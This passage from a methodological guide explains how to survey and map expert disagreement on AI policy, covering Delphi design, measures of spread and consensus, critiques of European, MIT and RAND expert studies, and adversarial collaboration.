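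Self-selection is a related problem. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed took part. Ojanen and colleagues invited 203 people to their European policy Delphi, and 22 answered the first questionnaire. Saeri and colleagues could track 826 invitations, of which 163 led to a completed survey. They also let experts nominate themselves on a public form, and acknowledge that these volunteers may worry about AI more than their peers do.

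Self-selection distorts some parts of a map more than others. If worried people are twice as likely to reply, the percentages will be wrong, but the list of arguments may still be nearly complete, because one sceptic is enough to state the sceptical case. Organisers of a small volunteer panel should therefore publish the reasons with some confidence and the head counts with very little. The list will still have gaps if nobody from a particular camp replies.

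Companies are the group most likely to be missing from a study of frontier AI. The European Delphi's second round included only one person from industry. If eight more had answered and all had defended self-regulation, the share rejecting it would have fallen from 80% to below 60%, the study's minimum for reporting any consensus. The organisers would also have learned things that outsiders can't easily know, such as what a safeguard costs to run.

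Companies have an interest in the outcome, so it makes sense to use their arguments and evidence but report their ratings separately. If they refuse to take part, the organiser can reconstruct their case from consultation responses, ask a former employee to check it, and label it as a reconstruction.

It is also unclear whether experts should rate only what they specialise in. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate the severity of only the risks they specialised in, which left between 34 and 163 raters for each risk. A cyberattack specialist knows more about cyberattacks than a labour economist does, but she may have chosen the subject because it worried her, and so may rate it as more severe. Specialists don't always show more concern, though. Overreliance on AI came eighth when the whole panel picked its top concerns, but only twentieth in the specialists' severity ratings. Asking both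 groups takes little extra work, and a large difference between their answers is worth investigating.

### When to ask the public

Experts can estimate how many people a system will put out of work, but they have no special authority on normative questions, such as how much unemployment is acceptable in exchange for cheaper medicine. The public should take part when a choice depends on values and ordinary people will live with the result. Most people have nothing useful to add on technical questions, such as whether a safeguard still works after a model is retrained, and their answers would mainly reflect the news coverage they had read.

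A study can combine the two groups by having the public propose measures and experts estimate their costs. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) started from measures that lay people had suggested against harms from AI in the media, including 31 against political manipulation. Lay people also rated the measures, and a panel of specialists, who were the researchers themselves, estimated what each would cost. Lay raters gave government legal action against news organisations that spread fake news an average of 5.8 out of 7, but the specialists classed it as nonviable because it would conflict with press freedom in a democracy. Both groups liked requiring publishers to disclose their use of AI, which received the full 7 from the public and the lowest cost rating from the specialists.

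The researchers then used a computer to search for good combinations of measures, scoring each by the harm it was expected to reduce, its cost and its popularity. With equal weights, the search selected only a few cheap and popular measures, but when harm reduction counted most, it selected a long and varied list. Choosing the weights is therefore a value judgment, and an official who uses such a tool should publish the weights. The harm scores came from a language model imitating lay raters, so the resulting packages are only a starting point for discussion.

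### Measuring the spread

Suppose two panels of ten experts use a scale from 1 (strongly opposed) to 5 (strongly in favour) to say whether developers should need a licence to train very large models.

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Number choosing 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0, 1, 8, 1, 0 | 4, 1, 0, 1, 4 |
| Mean | 3 | 3 |
| Median | 3 | 3 |
| Interquartile range | 0 | 4 |
| Share on the median | 80% | 0% |
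| Share within one point of the median | 100% | 20% |

A minister who sees only the mean would conclude that both panels are neutral. That is true of Panel A, but Panel B is split into two camps with nobody neutral, and a moderate compromise might please none of its members. The median is also misleading because it falls in the gap between the camps.

The interquartile range shows the disagreement in Panel B immediately, but it can miss a minority of less than a quarter. If eight experts choose 2 and two choose 5, the range is zero, although a fifth of the panel is at the far end of the scale. The share within one point of the median would be 80%, which at least shows that some answers lie further away. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends the median for a single central estimate that a few odd answers shouldn't distort. That is a reasonable use, but a map of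 disagreement needs to report those odd answers separately.

If the organiser knows which camps to expect, the gap between their medians shows whether they are on opposite sides. Field published means for each professional group, which can be compared in much the same way. On whether people overstate catastrophic risks, safety researchers averaged 1.57 and industry staff 3.57, a gap of two points on a five-point scale. On whether advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation, the gap was only 0.35. The groups were tiny, but a regulator could cautiously infer that they disagree more about whether people could control such a system than about whether it would resist them. Measures of a crux, or of how much a statement divides groups of voters, have narrower uses and are best explained alongside the procedures that use them.

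No single number reliably detects a distribution with two peaks, so it is best to look at a chart of the responses. Brandt and Segal describe a clear example in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, which reports a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. Asked how concentrated frontier AI would be in 2035, 46% of respondents expected a few actors to control it and 54% expected it to spread to dozens, with few in between. An average would have fallen close to the middle of the scale, where there was hardly anyone. Brandt and Segal think the camps probably differ over whether better AI will keep requiring ever more computing power. The questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, also defined each end of the scale and included a separate question about respondents' confidence, which makes it harder to attribute the split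 to wording.

The appendix to the European Delphi contains a less obvious example. Respondents ranked five priorities for AI governance, and making AI systems transparent, fair and trustworthy came first overall. But its interquartile range was 4, the largest possible on that scale, so at least six of the 21 respondents put it first and at least six put it last. They may have disagreed fundamentally about its importance, or some may have read the scale backwards, since 1 meant most important here and least important in another question. Only their written comments could show which explanation is right, and this is a good reason to require a comment with every extreme answer.

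The form of the question affects the spread too. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, varied much more than their estimates of probabilities. Some of the extra spread comes from the scale, because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a number of attackers has no upper limit. One expert also seems to have overlooked the study's starting figure and gave an answer three times lower.

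All of these measures differ from a confidence interval, which describes how precisely a study has estimated the panel's average. Saeri and colleagues give an interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for their 21.5% estimate, but the individual experts' answers could be much further apart.

### One result, two verdicts

Ojanen and colleagues asked about severe restrictions on larger models. The responses met their rule for "high" consensus but did not count as consensus under the stricter rule of Saeri and colleagues. Of the 22 respondents, one (5%) chose "very unlikely", nine (41%) "unlikely", nine (41%) "neutral" and two (9%) "likely". The published mean of 2.68 implies that the remaining respondent chose "very likely".

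The median answer is "neutral", and 20 of the 22 answers (91%) are within one point of it. The item therefore meets the stricter rule's 90% requirement but fails its other requirement, that more than 60% of answers fall on the median itself.

The 90% requirement detects a minority far from everyone else, and the 60% requirement detects a panel divided between nearby answers. Without the 60% requirement, a panel split evenly between "unlikely" and "likely" would count as agreeing, since both answers are one point from neutral.

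One different answer would also have changed the European label. If one person had chosen "likely" instead of "unlikely", the combined share of "unlikely" and "neutral" answers would have dropped from 82% to 77%, and the consensus to "medium". Respondents also rated how desirable the same restrictions would be, and the study reported a "low" consensus of 67% on that question. Yet both sets of answers have an interquartile range of 1. An official comparing the labels would think the panel agreed far more on how likely the restrictions were than on how desirable they would be, but there is little evidence for that.

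Saeri and colleagues found consensus on 81% of the items where the median rating of an actor's vulnerability was "extremely", but on only 14% where it was "moderately". The stricter two-part rule itself produces some of this difference. When the median is at the top of the scale, at least half of the panel must have chosen the top rating, so the item is already most of the way to the 60% the rule requires.

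A rule-maker should still prefer a strict threshold for agreement before writing that "experts agree", because with a loose one they will see agreement that isn't there and stop looking for objections. A strict threshold sometimes misses real agreement, but then the rule-maker only spends an extra hour reading.

The organiser should set the threshold before seeing the answers, and should combine neighbouring answers only if the official would act the same way on both. The European item did not meet this condition, because "unlikely" is a reason to stop preparing for severe restrictions and "neutral" is no reason to do anything. Numbers also fail to capture conditional answers, such as "yes, if the regulator has its own engineers". *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) warns that a narrowly numerical definition of consensus can suppress dissent or misrepresent partial agreement.

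### When a probability is the wrong answer

A measure of spread assumes that everyone's numbers mean the same thing, but probabilities of AI catastrophe often don't. The CSET brief *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) explains why with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. If asked for the probability of rolling a star, you might say 1/3, based on the sides you have seen. But only one side in six certainly has a star, so the evidence in favour amounts to 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Four sides could have one, so the Plausibility is 4/6. All three answers are honest, and they differ because you don't know what is on the unseen sides.

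Lohn describes an expert's view with three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). The probability is C/(C + N), so it doesn't depend on how large I is relative to the other two. An expert with C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and I = 0 and another with C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996 would both say 25%. The first thinks she understands the problem well and that a catastrophe is unlikely. The second has almost no evidence either way. A government might respond to the first by requiring safeguards now and to the second by paying for research.

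A large gap between two groups can be just as ambiguous. Lohn takes a sceptical group that gave a probability of 0.1% and a concerned group that gave 25%. Mathematically, both could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, and differ only in how much evidence they see against it. Their arguments suggest that their Beliefs did differ, but nobody had asked the groups for their Beliefs, so the probabilities alone can't show where they disagree.

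Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each view is ignorance, their combined Belief is 0.32. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, it is 0.03 or 0.04, depending on the formula. The questionnaire therefore has to ask experts which they mean, because an analyst who guesses can change the result about tenfold. People also have less practice at stating Belief than probability, and Lohn accepts that Belief may turn out to be less accurate.

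Probabilities work well for events with a track record, such as ordinary cyber intrusions, and for dated predictions that someone can later score, such as whether a parliament will pass a licensing law by 2028. They work poorly for harms that vary in severity. For those, an organiser can copy Saeri and colleagues, who had each expert spread 100 points across five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. For an unprecedented catastrophe, an official should ask for a probability together with the strength of the evidence on each side. A probability can't answer the question of who ought to bear the cost of safety, so the organiser should ask experts for a position and their reasons for it.

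## Running a policy Delphi

A policy Delphi collects positions and the reasons behind them from people who disagree. Murray Turoff first reported on the method in a 1970 journal paper, then gave fuller instructions in a chapter of Linstone and Turoff's handbook *The Delphi Method* (1975). Several recent Delphi studies of AI policy depart from those instructions in ways that affect what an official can learn from the studies.

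### How it differs from a forecasting Delphi

The first Delphi studies were mostly forecasts. *Delphi Process* (Brown, 1968), an introduction to the method written for the RAND Corporation, where it began, starts from the planner's need to forecast. A typical question was when some technology would arrive. Repeating such a question over several rounds makes sense because it has one right answer and the errors in individual guesses may partly cancel out.

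The question of whether AI developers should pay for outside testing has no such answer. Turoff therefore kept the anonymity and repeated rounds, but changed who takes part and what they do. The organiser recruits people from opposing sides, who rate policy options, give their reasons, and then rate each other's reasons.

Turoff saw the policy Delphi as preparation for a committee, not a replacement for one. Between ten and fifty people would take part, and a small committee would then use the results to write the policy. He had seen one person dominate large committees while others waited to see where the majority was heading, and hardly anyone would contradict a superior or give up a position they had taken in public. With an anonymous questionnaire, nobody has to commit publicly to a view until all the options have been presented.

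In an early example from 1970, the US government's Office of Emergency Preparedness and RAND ran a policy Delphi on civil defence, a subject on which they already knew people strongly disagreed. According to Turoff, respondents chose whether some statements should read "should" or "should not" and wrote the best arguments they could for the various sides.

Turoff thought a policy Delphi could clearly help to identify every option. He was less sure that it could estimate an option's consequences or acceptability, since that depends on knowing why people rate the option as they do. An AI developer might call mandatory testing unworkable because reliable tests don't exist, or because the company would have to pay for the testing. Both reasons produce the same rating, so the organiser has to ask for the reason as well.

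### Phases and scales

Turoff divided the work into six phases:

1. Formulate the issue.
2. List the options.
3. Find out where people stand, and which options divide them.
4. Ask those who disagree for their reasons.
5. Have the whole group evaluate the reasons.
6. Have the group rate the options again.

Running these phases one at a time would take about five rounds of questionnaires. Most organisers use three or four by drafting the obvious options themselves and asking for positions and reasons together in the first round.

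He recommended four rating scales as a minimum, each with four answers.

| Scale | What respondents rate | Answers | What the top answer means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desirability | Options | Very desirable, desirable, undesirable, very undesirable | Worth doing on its own merits, with little or no harm |
| Feasibility | Options | Definitely feasible, possibly feasible, possibly unfeasible, definitely unfeasible | Needs no further research and faces no political obstacle |
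| Importance | Reasons | Very important, important, slightly important, unimportant | Bears directly on the issue and has to be dealt with first |
| Confidence | Reasons | Certain, reliable, risky, unreliable | Safe to base a decision on |

Desirability and feasibility need separate scales because people often want things they consider impossible. Turoff found that options rated desirable but infeasible provoked the most discussion and sometimes led respondents to invent better ones. Importance and confidence also need separate scales, because a respondent may be sure that an argument is false but still rate it important, knowing that her opponents believe it.

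None of the scales has a neutral midpoint. Turoff argued that a neutral answer adds very little to a policy debate, and that people think harder when they have to take a side. Anyone who can't decide may answer "no judgment". Leaving out the midpoint upset some people who thought consensus was the only proper aim of a Delphi. A better objection is that some respondents will pick a side at random to get through the form. Asking for a written reason with each extreme answer should catch some of them.

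### The first questionnaire

Suppose a regulator wants to know who should test a frontier model before its release. The organisers could begin with four options: the developer tests it, a government institute tests it, a licensed private auditor tests it, or the law requires no test. Busy experts don't want to spend a round listing options everyone already knows, as they would if the organisers started with a blank page. Turoff warned that respondents lose patience with organisers who don't understand the subject.

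Options that respondents add later get less scrutiny because they miss a round, so it helps to have a few committed opponents check the list before it goes out. Ojanen and colleagues did something similar for their European study of AI governance, testing their questions on experts at a Brussels roundtable in October 2023, six months before the first questionnaire.

Each statement should contain one claim. "Private auditors should test frontier models and be able to block their release" contains two, so someone who supports the testing but not the veto cannot answer it accurately. The organisers should split it. Conditional statements are fine and often the most useful to a drafter, for example "If there are too few qualified auditors, a government institute should do the testing".

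Turoff observed that votes on policy statements are very sensitive to wording. Organisers should let respondents propose a different wording and add it as a new item alongside the old one. If a small rewording changes many votes, it has probably exposed the condition on which people's support depends.

His practical advice is still useful. At least two people should run the study so that one can check the other, and one of them should know the subject without being committed to a side. They should allow a month or more to write the first questionnaire and test it on colleagues who didn't help write it. He also liked to include a few people who reliably have unexpected ideas.

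### Sending the reasons back

The second questionnaire is the hardest to write. Turoff expected it to contain five to ten times as much material as the first. In the civil defence study, the first round had about 70 items, and the respondents produced roughly eight times that amount. The organisers have to merge duplicates and shorten the rest without losing any argument that only one person made.

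The group now rates the reasons. In the testing example, one respondent may have written that auditors would leak trade secrets, and another that a government institute couldn't hire enough engineers. Everyone rates how important each claim is and how confident they are in it. The regulator then learns whether supporters of private audits also believe that auditors would leak trade secrets.

After the second round, the organisers rank the options by desirability and the reasons under each by importance. They also mark items where the votes form two camps, items where the votes spread evenly across the scale, and items that only a few people felt able to judge. Turoff wanted further comments on all of these before anyone voted again.

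He also described a simple index of polarisation, proposed by the planner Jerry Schneider, for ranking items by how far apart the groups on a panel are. Take the average vote of each group, find the difference between every pair of groups, and add the differences up:

*P* = |*a* − *b*| + |*a* − *c*| + |*b* − *c*|

Here *a*, *b* and *c* are the average ratings of three groups. If developers rate private audits at 1.5 on the four-point scale, officials at 3 and safety researchers at 3.5, the index is 1.5 + 2 + 0.5 = 4. If the groups had averaged 2.4, 2.5 and 2.6, it would be 0.4, and the organisers could spend their time on something else. The index misses splits inside a group. If half of the developers strongly support an option and half strongly oppose it, and the other groups divide in the same way, the index is zero. The organisers should therefore look at the individual votes too.

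### When to stop

A consensus Delphi can stop once the answers stabilize or reach a set level of agreement. It makes more sense to stop a policy Delphi when a round produces no new options or reasons and each side accepts the summary of its own case, even if the votes are still far apart.

Stopping after two rounds is usually too early. Turoff described respondents who can't imagine that an intelligent person might disagree with them. When they see opposing votes in the second round, they assume the others have misunderstood and write a few lines to correct them. They don't find out until the third round that the other side has answered and thinks its own view has merit. They then start to argue carefully, so the best material often arrives in time for a fourth round.

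A panel may start out divided and reach agreement, or it may start out in agreement and become more divided as members discover that the question is harder than it looked. The second outcome is just as useful to someone about to write a law.

Each round takes time, and some panelists drop out. Ojanen and colleagues kept each of their two questionnaires open for three weeks, with three weeks in between. At that pace, a three-round study takes 15 weeks, plus at least a month of drafting. A regulator with a consultation deadline in three months would have to shorten the rounds or choose another method.

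### The European policy Delphi of 2024

Earlier Delphi work on AI mostly sought agreement. Stahl, Brooks and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring ethics and human rights in artificial intelligence*, ran a three-stage study to find out which ethical problems were most pressing and what to do about them. Their experts agreed to some extent on the problems but very little on the remedies. They rated education, investigative journalism and the exchange of good practice highest, and did not place legislation among the most promising options.

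Stahl and colleagues blamed the result partly on the vagueness of the term "AI". Broad remedies may also have done well because hardly anyone objects to education. Either way, lawmakers considering the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in 2021, would have found these experts' reasons for doubting legislation more useful than a high score for journalism. A policy Delphi would have made those reasons the subject of the next round.

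Ojanen and colleagues ran such a study for European AI governance and published it in December 2025. Twenty-two people answered the first questionnaire in April 2024: eight academics, seven people from NGOs and think tanks, five officials from the Commission and the European Parliament, and two people from industry. Of the 19 who answered the second, 12 had also answered the first, so 29 of the 203 people invited answered at least one questionnaire.

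In the first questionnaire, respondents rated how desirable and how probable each of eight statements about the future was, on scales from 1 to 5. The averages were as follows.

| Statement | Desirability | Probability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust global AI governance exists by 2030 | 4.38 | 2.91 | +1.47 |
| The EU sets up new forms of citizen participation, such as citizen panels | 4.14 | 2.82 | +1.32 |
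| Public digital infrastructure and open-source systems are a core part of the EU's success | 3.95 | 3.09 | +0.86 |
| The European AI Office becomes a powerful enforcer within five years | 3.91 | 3.23 | +0.68 |
| Governments severely restrict larger models for safety reasons | 3.33 | 2.68 | +0.65 |
| The AI Act's risk-based approach proves future-proof | 3.70 | 3.10 | +0.60 |
| EU regulation hinders innovation and drives companies away | 1.86 | 2.64 | −0.78 |
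| AI develops too fast for governments to keep up | 1.67 | 4.18 | −2.51 |

Ojanen and colleagues called this a desirability-probability gap and concluded that experts saw the policies they most wanted as the least likely, which slightly overstates the results. The average probability ratings for the six developments the panel favoured were between 2.68 and 3.23, close to the neutral midpoint of 3. On global governance, 37% of respondents chose unlikely, 28% likely and 36% neutral. The panel rated severe restrictions on larger models the least probable of the six, but also the least desirable. The widest gap in the table is for governments falling behind, which the panel both feared and expected.

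The neutral answers illustrate Turoff's complaint, since more than a third of the panel gave no indication of whether to expect a global agreement. The researchers also asked about probability, where he would have asked about feasibility. A treaty may be workable and still unlikely because governments don't want it. An official needs to know whether the problem is technical or political, since more technical work won't help with reluctant governments.

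### Enforcement and self-regulation

Respondents to the second questionnaire rated six ways to keep EU regulation up to date as AI changed. Enough resources for the AI Office and national authorities came first, with 84% calling them somewhat or very important. Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision, came last, although the EU has been using them more. A definition of AI that is not tied to a particular technology, which EU lawmakers also favour, rated lower than enforcement too. One respondent wrote that the EU needed "very competent authorities that can both enforce and advise".

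The study concluded that implementation would matter more than a law's scope or technical details. That is plausible, but it was easy to agree with because nobody had to say where the money for enforcement should come from, or which other task the authorities should drop. Having to make such trade-offs can change the answers a lot. Elsewhere in the study, respondents rated citizen participation as highly desirable, but it came last when they had to rank five priorities.

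The panel's rejection of self-regulation is also less clear than the 80% figure suggests. The statement combined technical standards, conformity assessments and codes of practice, which are different instruments of self-regulation. In the same questionnaire, 55% said that developing standards with industry was important for keeping the rules up to date, and only 17% said it was unimportant. These answers are compatible because panellists can want standards without wanting to rely on them, but a drafter who took the 80% as a reason to abandon standards would have misread the panel.

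One respondent's comment was more informative than the percentage. The respondent argued that competition made self-regulation unsuitable and cited the UK, where developers had promised early access for testing and, the respondent said, had not given it. Another participant could have checked or disputed that claim, but the questionnaire did not include it.

### How far the European study mapped disagreement

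Ojanen and colleagues did not send the full first-round results back to the panel. The second questionnaire included only some general findings and consisted mostly of new questions. Their reasons were that there was too much material, that they wanted to discuss specific policies, and that seven of the second-round respondents were newcomers with no earlier answers to revise. They also report finding more agreement, "or at least neutrality", than they had expected.

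The panelists didn't see detailed results, so group pressure probably didn't produce the agreement. It more likely came from the mix of people on the panel and from questions that had a comfortable middle answer. But the design also meant nobody had to respond to an opponent's argument. In effect, the researchers ran two related surveys with room for comments. They recorded positions and some reasons, which covers Turoff's first four phases fairly well, but the respondents never evaluated each other's reasons or voted again.

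Judging by the results, a third round should have started with the questions that divided the panel. The panel was split on whether the EU should regulate chips and computing power, with 58% in favour and 21% against. It leaned against making frontier AI safety the main focus of international cooperation, but the answers varied widely. Answers in the second questionnaire varied most on the value of a new international scientific body, with the middle half covering three points on a five-point scale.

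That last item gave "Intergovernmental Panel for Climate Change for AI" and "CERN for AI" as examples of the same thing. The first kind of body reviews other people's research, whereas CERN is a laboratory. Two respondents wrote elsewhere that they wanted a CERN for AI, and it is hard to know whether they also wanted another review panel. The apparent disagreement may come partly from the wording, and one more round with two separate items would have settled whether it did.

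The comments also showed that respondents who gave similar ratings for the overall level of risk from AI had different risks in mind. Some were thinking of near-term harm to society and others of long-term threats to human existence. The article quotes only some of the comments because the full set was too long to publish. A complete list of the arguments, even in shortened form, would have been more useful to a rule-maker.

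Five respondents in each round worked for the Commission or the Parliament, and an EU research programme funded the study. This gave the findings a route to rule-makers, though it isn't evidence that any of them used the findings. The second questionnaire was still open when the EU adopted the final AI Act on 13 June 2024, so the findings could only inform its enforcement and later amendments. In 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify its digital laws, and Ojanen and colleagues warned that this might remove some of the enforcement powers their panel had considered essential.

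### The MIT study

A core team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland ran the survey of AI risks by Saeri and colleagues. It was much larger than the European study and followed the classic format more closely. Its 272 experts, including nine who worked for frontier AI companies and 12 who worked for governments, answered questionnaires in September, October and November 2025. In the later rounds, they saw charts of the group's ratings and the written comments explaining them, and could change their own answers.

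The researchers described Delphi as a method for building consensus, but they went further than most consensus studies in examining the disagreement that remained. They divided it into empirical and normative disputes and suggested that adversarial collaboration might resolve what their own study could not.

They may have been wrong to call the disagreement about who is responsible for AI risks largely normative. The questionnaire defined responsibility as a combination of whether an actor ought to address a risk, whether it has the skills to do so, and how much it contributes to the harm. Only the first is a question of values. An expert who gave cloud companies a middling score might have thought that they had a strong duty but no ability to act, or the reverse. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the three. Asking about them separately would have shown how much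 of the dispute more evidence could settle.

The comments suggest that the disagreement was partly factual. One expert wanted to hold users more responsible than developers for discrimination by AI systems, and compared AI to knives, writing that manufacturers would end up making blunt knives if the law blamed them for stabbings. Another argued that cloud providers were highly responsible because many developers switch on the provider's tool for detecting bias and trust it to work. A researcher could find out how many developers do that. A policy Delphi would have asked both experts to rate the claim and then say whether it changed their view of who should be liable.

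The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design but had no influence on the analysis. The researchers addressed their recommendations to policymakers, among others. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public summary of the results, attributes three policy implications to the experts: stronger controls, rules with enforcement, and international coordination. Some experts did call for enforcement in their comments, but Saeri and colleagues say in their list of limitations that they did not ask which measures would work. An official who reads only the summary could mistake the researchers' conclusions for the experts' survey answers.

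### Letting a language model summarise the answers

Written comments are the most valuable part of a policy Delphi, but their volume was one reason the European researchers did not send theirs back to the experts. Saeri and colleagues handled the volume by using language models to summarize the comments on each topic. Experts saw each summary with the original comments underneath. The researchers say they reviewed and verified all AI-generated material.

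One published summary covers 12 comments on AI systems that pursue goals of their own. It begins with experts who expect serious harm, moves on to doubts about whether current safeguards would help, and ends with those who think that AI has no real goals. The summary is decent: it includes the minority view and states that the two sides disagree. But it uses phrases such as "multiple experts" and "some argue" when numbers would have been easy to give for only 12 comments. The sceptics also come last, so a reader who stops halfway would miss them.

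Readers may also confuse the summary with the evidence. An expert rating the risk that AI works less well for some groups of people quoted two remarks by "other experts". One remark began "Experts raise fundamental questions about how to judge harm", which reads much more like the machine's summary than a panelist's comment. If it did come from the summary, the expert was responding to the model's summary of the discussion.

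Organisers should still use language models, but carefully, because people have trouble with the same task. A 1968 National Industrial Conference Board study of American national priorities involved 70 prominent people. The staff printed their comments in full, perhaps because the participants were so distinguished, and Turoff found the result "a little painful to wade through". A language model could sort that material in minutes.

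It would be safer to have the model group the comments by position and write a paragraph for each, with the number of people who hold it and links to their comments. The organisers can then ask one person from each group whether the paragraph is fair. The smallest groups need this check most, because a model asked for a short summary is likely to drop them first.

### RAND's study of legal options

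*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) came closest to the questions that legislators face. RAND invited US-based experts to assess 11 categories of legal and policy measures over three rounds in January and February 2025. The aim was to find measures that would encourage people to reduce the chance of a catastrophe, such as one involving biological weapons or a loss of human control.

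The experts were not optimistic about most of the measures. They saw the most promise in incentives to find and disclose risks and in voluntary safety standards, and the least in mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors. They thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures in the next five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues therefore advised decision-makers to focus on measures that don't need federal involvement, such as legal protection for researchers who look for flaws in AI systems.

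RAND's own summary puts the size of the panel at 24 experts, while ThinkTankWeekly's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026), a short digest of the report by an outside website, puts it at 16. The smaller number might include only those who completed every round, which would mean a third of the panel dropped out, but neither summary gives that explanation. RAND's figure is safer to cite because RAND ran the study.

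The two summaries also differ on whether the experts considered the categories desirable, which matters more than the head count. Romanosky and colleagues report that both the desirability and the feasibility of most categories were uncertain. According to ThinkTankWeekly, the experts considered nearly all of them desirable and doubted only whether they were feasible in the current political climate. If experts want mandatory audits but think Congress won't pass them, a sympathetic state legislature could go ahead, but if they aren't sure that audits are a good idea, it should first find out why.

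The American experts' preference for voluntary standards seems to contradict the European panel's rejection of self-regulation. Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. The Europeans said what the EU should rely on, while the Americans considered what was feasible in the United States when judging which options were promising. If the panels had answered each other's questions, their positions might have been reversed. A single ranking of "promising" options is therefore risky because it mixes what experts want with what they think politicians will accept. A politician who defers to the ranking may be relying on the experts' guess about what she would accept.

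RAND's advice was meant for decision-makers, but that does not show that they used it. Showing that a rule-maker used any of these studies would require a consultation document, committee report or draft that cites the study, preferably with a change in the text that followed.

### When a study is going wrong

Vague questions are the easiest problem to spot, because respondents complain about them. Ojanen and colleagues discarded a question about the importance of five goals because some respondents had rated each goal separately while others had ranked them. The vagueness was less obvious when Saeri and colleagues asked experts to estimate risks in a world where governments and companies take "pragmatic" measures, without listing the measures. The average probability of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%, but some experts may have imagined strict licensing and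 others a few internal checks. The researchers deliberately kept the description short to avoid steering respondents, which is defensible for a broad survey, but a regulator who wants to know the effect of a specific rule needs to describe that rule.

Dropout is harder to see, and it can create agreement without anyone changing their mind. Suppose a panel of 20 splits 12 to 8, and six of the eight quit because nobody has responded to their arguments. Now 12 of the remaining 14, or 86%, agree. Turoff called this an "artificial" consensus and warned that it happens when organisers fail to explore a strong minority view. Of the 272 experts in the MIT study, 58 did not complete all three rounds. In the European study, 10 of the 22 first-round respondents did not return. Ojanen and colleagues noticed no systematic difference between the answers of newcomers and returning experts, but it is more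 useful to compare those who left with those who stayed. Organisers can do this using the first-round answers and should publish the result.

People can feel pressure to conform even when their answers are anonymous, because they still see what the majority thinks. A change in the votes without any new reason in the comments is a warning sign. RAND's experts became more sceptical about the feasibility of most measures as the study went on. They may have learned from each other, or drifted towards the views of the most pessimistic members. They may also have been reacting to the news, since President Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI the same day. Asking everyone who changes an answer to pick a reason, such as "a new argument", "new events" or "I misread the question", would do much to distinguish these explanations.

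Organisers of a policy Delphi need to follow individuals to show them their previous votes and find out who has left. Complete anonymity, which Turoff wanted, makes this difficult because even the organisers cannot connect answers to names. The European researchers kept respondents unknown to each other but could identify them. It would be better for each respondent to choose a code and declare interests on a separate form.

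A final report can still leave out minority views even if the earlier steps went well. San Mateo County in California consulted about 80 residents from many different groups on how to organise its government. The study produced some new options and showed where people agreed. But Turoff noted that the organisers had not explored the reasons for the disagreements, so the county had no way to deal with them. Consensus labels can have a similar effect in a modern study. Saeri and colleagues define consensus as more than 60% of answers on the median in their main text but more than 50% in the supplement, so anyone relying on the labels should check them against the published data.

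The simplest way to protect a minority position is to let the people who hold it correct and add to the report's description of it. Before publication, the organisers send each group the paragraph that describes its position and ask for corrections within a week. If someone replies that the paragraph omits their main argument, the organisers add it in that person's words and state how many people share it.

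## Running an adversarial collaboration

A policy Delphi gives an official a list of positions and the reasons for each. In an adversarial collaboration, the opponents also look together for evidence that would change someone's mind. This takes each person far more time than a questionnaire, so it makes most sense when a dispute has two or three recognisable camps.

### Where the rules come from

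In the 1980s the psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez kept getting opposite results on whether people perform better when they help set their own goals. Erez found that they did, while Latham found that assigned goals worked just as well. Edwin Locke, a colleague of both, mediated while they designed a series of experiments together, which the three published in 1988. Most of the difference in their results came from how the experimenters had assigned the goals. Latham's staff had explained why a goal was reasonable, while Erez's had only announced it.

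Kahneman drew up a set of rules for adversarial collaboration. According to *Bioethics and the value of disagreement*, he was frustrated with debates in which scholars talked past each other and cited only the evidence that suited them. He published the rules in 2001 with Ralph Hertwig, his opponent in a dispute about how people judge probabilities, and Barbara Mellers, their arbiter. Kahneman and Hertwig still disagreed at the end and wrote separate conclusions.

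Suppose a legislature wants to require outside testing of frontier AI models before release. Supporters believe outside testers find dangerous capabilities that a developer's own staff miss, while opponents believe the testers mostly repeat the developer's work and delay the release.

1. The two sides state the dispute in words that both accept. "Is outside testing worth it?" is a bad start because it mixes a fact with a judgment about cost. "Do outside testers find serious problems that the developer missed?" is better.
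2. Each side summarises the other's case and revises the summary until the other side is satisfied with it.
3. They agree on a test, and each side writes down beforehand what every possible result would mean for its view. In this case, an outside team and the developer's team could examine the same unreleased model for the same number of weeks.
4. They appoint an arbiter whom both trust. The arbiter keeps the written predictions, controls the data and settles arguments about the design.
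5. They run the test, and each side may then propose a follow-up.
6. They publish the results together, whichever side the results favour. If they still disagree about the meaning, each adds a short statement of its own.

The written predictions matter because people misremember what they expected once they have seen the result. Kahneman also wanted participants to accept in advance that the first study would be inconclusive, since a disappointing result tends to give people new ideas about what the experiment should have tested. If one side withdraws, his rules let the arbiter publish with the other side and explain what happened. A company that signed the agreement at the start therefore can't prevent publication of a result it dislikes by withdrawing.

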